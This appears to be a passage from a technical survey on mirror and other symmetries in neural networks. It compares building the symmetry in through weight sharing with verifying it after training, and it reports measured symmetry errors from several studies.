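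A proof assistant can check the mathematics of a design once for all weights. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (Sargsyan, 2026) does this for networks that must build the output for a sequence by joining the outputs for its parts. But such a proof does not cover the code. For weight sharing, one can check whether the weights in the exported model file satisfy the weight condition. The designer already knows the permutations, so this takes a single pass over the weights. It also catches later changes, such as further training that updates shared weights separately.

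### Symmetry after ordinary training

Bökman and Kahl measured how close to symmetric networks become through training alone. They trained about 20 networks of each type to classify small photographs, where mirroring should not change the result. The error in the table is the average difference between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, relative to the size of the outputs. The "penalty" is a term added to the training loss that grows with this difference.

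| Training | Relative error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 0.41 | 87.9% |
| With randomly mirrored images | 0.28 | 90.1% |
| Mirrored images, penalty throughout | 0.063 | 89.2% |
| Mirrored images, penalty after 20% of training | 0.13 | 90.2% |
| Symmetry built into the first two layers, late penalty | 0.12 | 91.5% |
| Symmetry built into every layer | 0.0000013 | 89.9% |

The last network has half as many parameters as an ordinary one and almost the same accuracy. Among the others, only the network with the penalty has an error below 0.2. Its error of 0.063 is an average over images, so the worst case may be much larger.

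The penalty also made the weights nearly symmetric. Bökman and Kahl mirrored the filters of each network, matched them with the originals and averaged the two sets of weights. This reduced accuracy by 4% (in relative terms) for networks trained without the penalty and by 0.2% for those trained with it. Training with a penalty should therefore make difference bounds more useful, since they depend on a good alignment.

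Shahverdi and colleagues looked for the same structure in small networks trained with a similar penalty. They fitted the linear map that best predicts a layer's values for a mirrored image from its values for the original. In networks that reconstruct their input, the relative error after the first activation was 0.03 with tanh but 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the next linear layer, the GELU error fell to 0.11. They attribute this to the identity σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, which holds for both GELU and ReLU and needs two linear layers to take effect. Looking for matching neurons in a single layer can therefore miss a symmetry the network has learned.

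Ordinary training looks much worse in the results of Ibort and colleagues. Their networks learn to solve the Poisson equation on a grid of 16 by 12 points, given a source inside the rectangle and values on its boundary. The exact solution respects the rectangle's two mirror symmetries and its half-turn. For one network of each type, trained on 400 examples, they compared the output for a transformed input with the transformed output for the original input. The relative error was at most about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the networks with built-in symmetry. For ordinary convolutional networks it was 1.3 to 1.5, about what one would expect from two unrelated outputs of the same size.

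The best ordinary network was still fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 10% on test data. If mirrored test inputs are as likely as the originals, its outputs on such data can typically violate the symmetry by at most about 20%. The much larger figure presumably arises because the error measure for these linear networks weights all possible inputs equally, including rough ones unlike the smooth training data. A verifier that checks a whole box of inputs would also include the rough ones.

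Built-in symmetry did not guarantee accuracy. The best symmetric design had a quarter of the mean squared error of the best ordinary network, but a simpler symmetric design had about three times the ordinary network's error.

### Choosing between construction and verification

Weight sharing guarantees the symmetry whatever values the shared weights take, so the guarantee survives retraining and does not depend on a solver finishing. Weight sharing also works for networks far too large to verify. But the designer has to choose the symmetry and the hidden permutations before training, and Bökman and Kahl describe that choice as a difficult problem. Shahverdi and colleagues leave open whether it is better in practice to constrain the layers or let the network learn the symmetry from data.

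Building the symmetry in also works poorly when the symmetry is only approximate, as in the bridge example. If the correct outputs for an input and its mirror image deviate from exact symmetry by d, a perfectly symmetric network must be wrong by at least d/2 on one of them. A verifier can allow for this deviation with the tolerance.

Some symmetries should hold only in part of the input space. Under the rules of the air, two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right, so a network following this rule should not be mirror-symmetric for those encounters. A precondition on the verified property can exclude them, whereas weight sharing would impose the symmetry everywhere. Averaging the network's outputs over mirrored inputs only outside the excluded region would be possible, but the output could jump at the region's edge.

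For a network that is already trained, and perhaps already approved, the choice is between verifying it and adding a wrapper that either averages its outputs over symmetric inputs or first converts each input to a standard form. A wrapper changes the outputs, so earlier tests and proofs no longer apply directly. A verified tolerance limits that change. If the mirror property holds with tolerance M, averaging moves each score by at most M/2, so it cannot change a decision whose lead is more than M.
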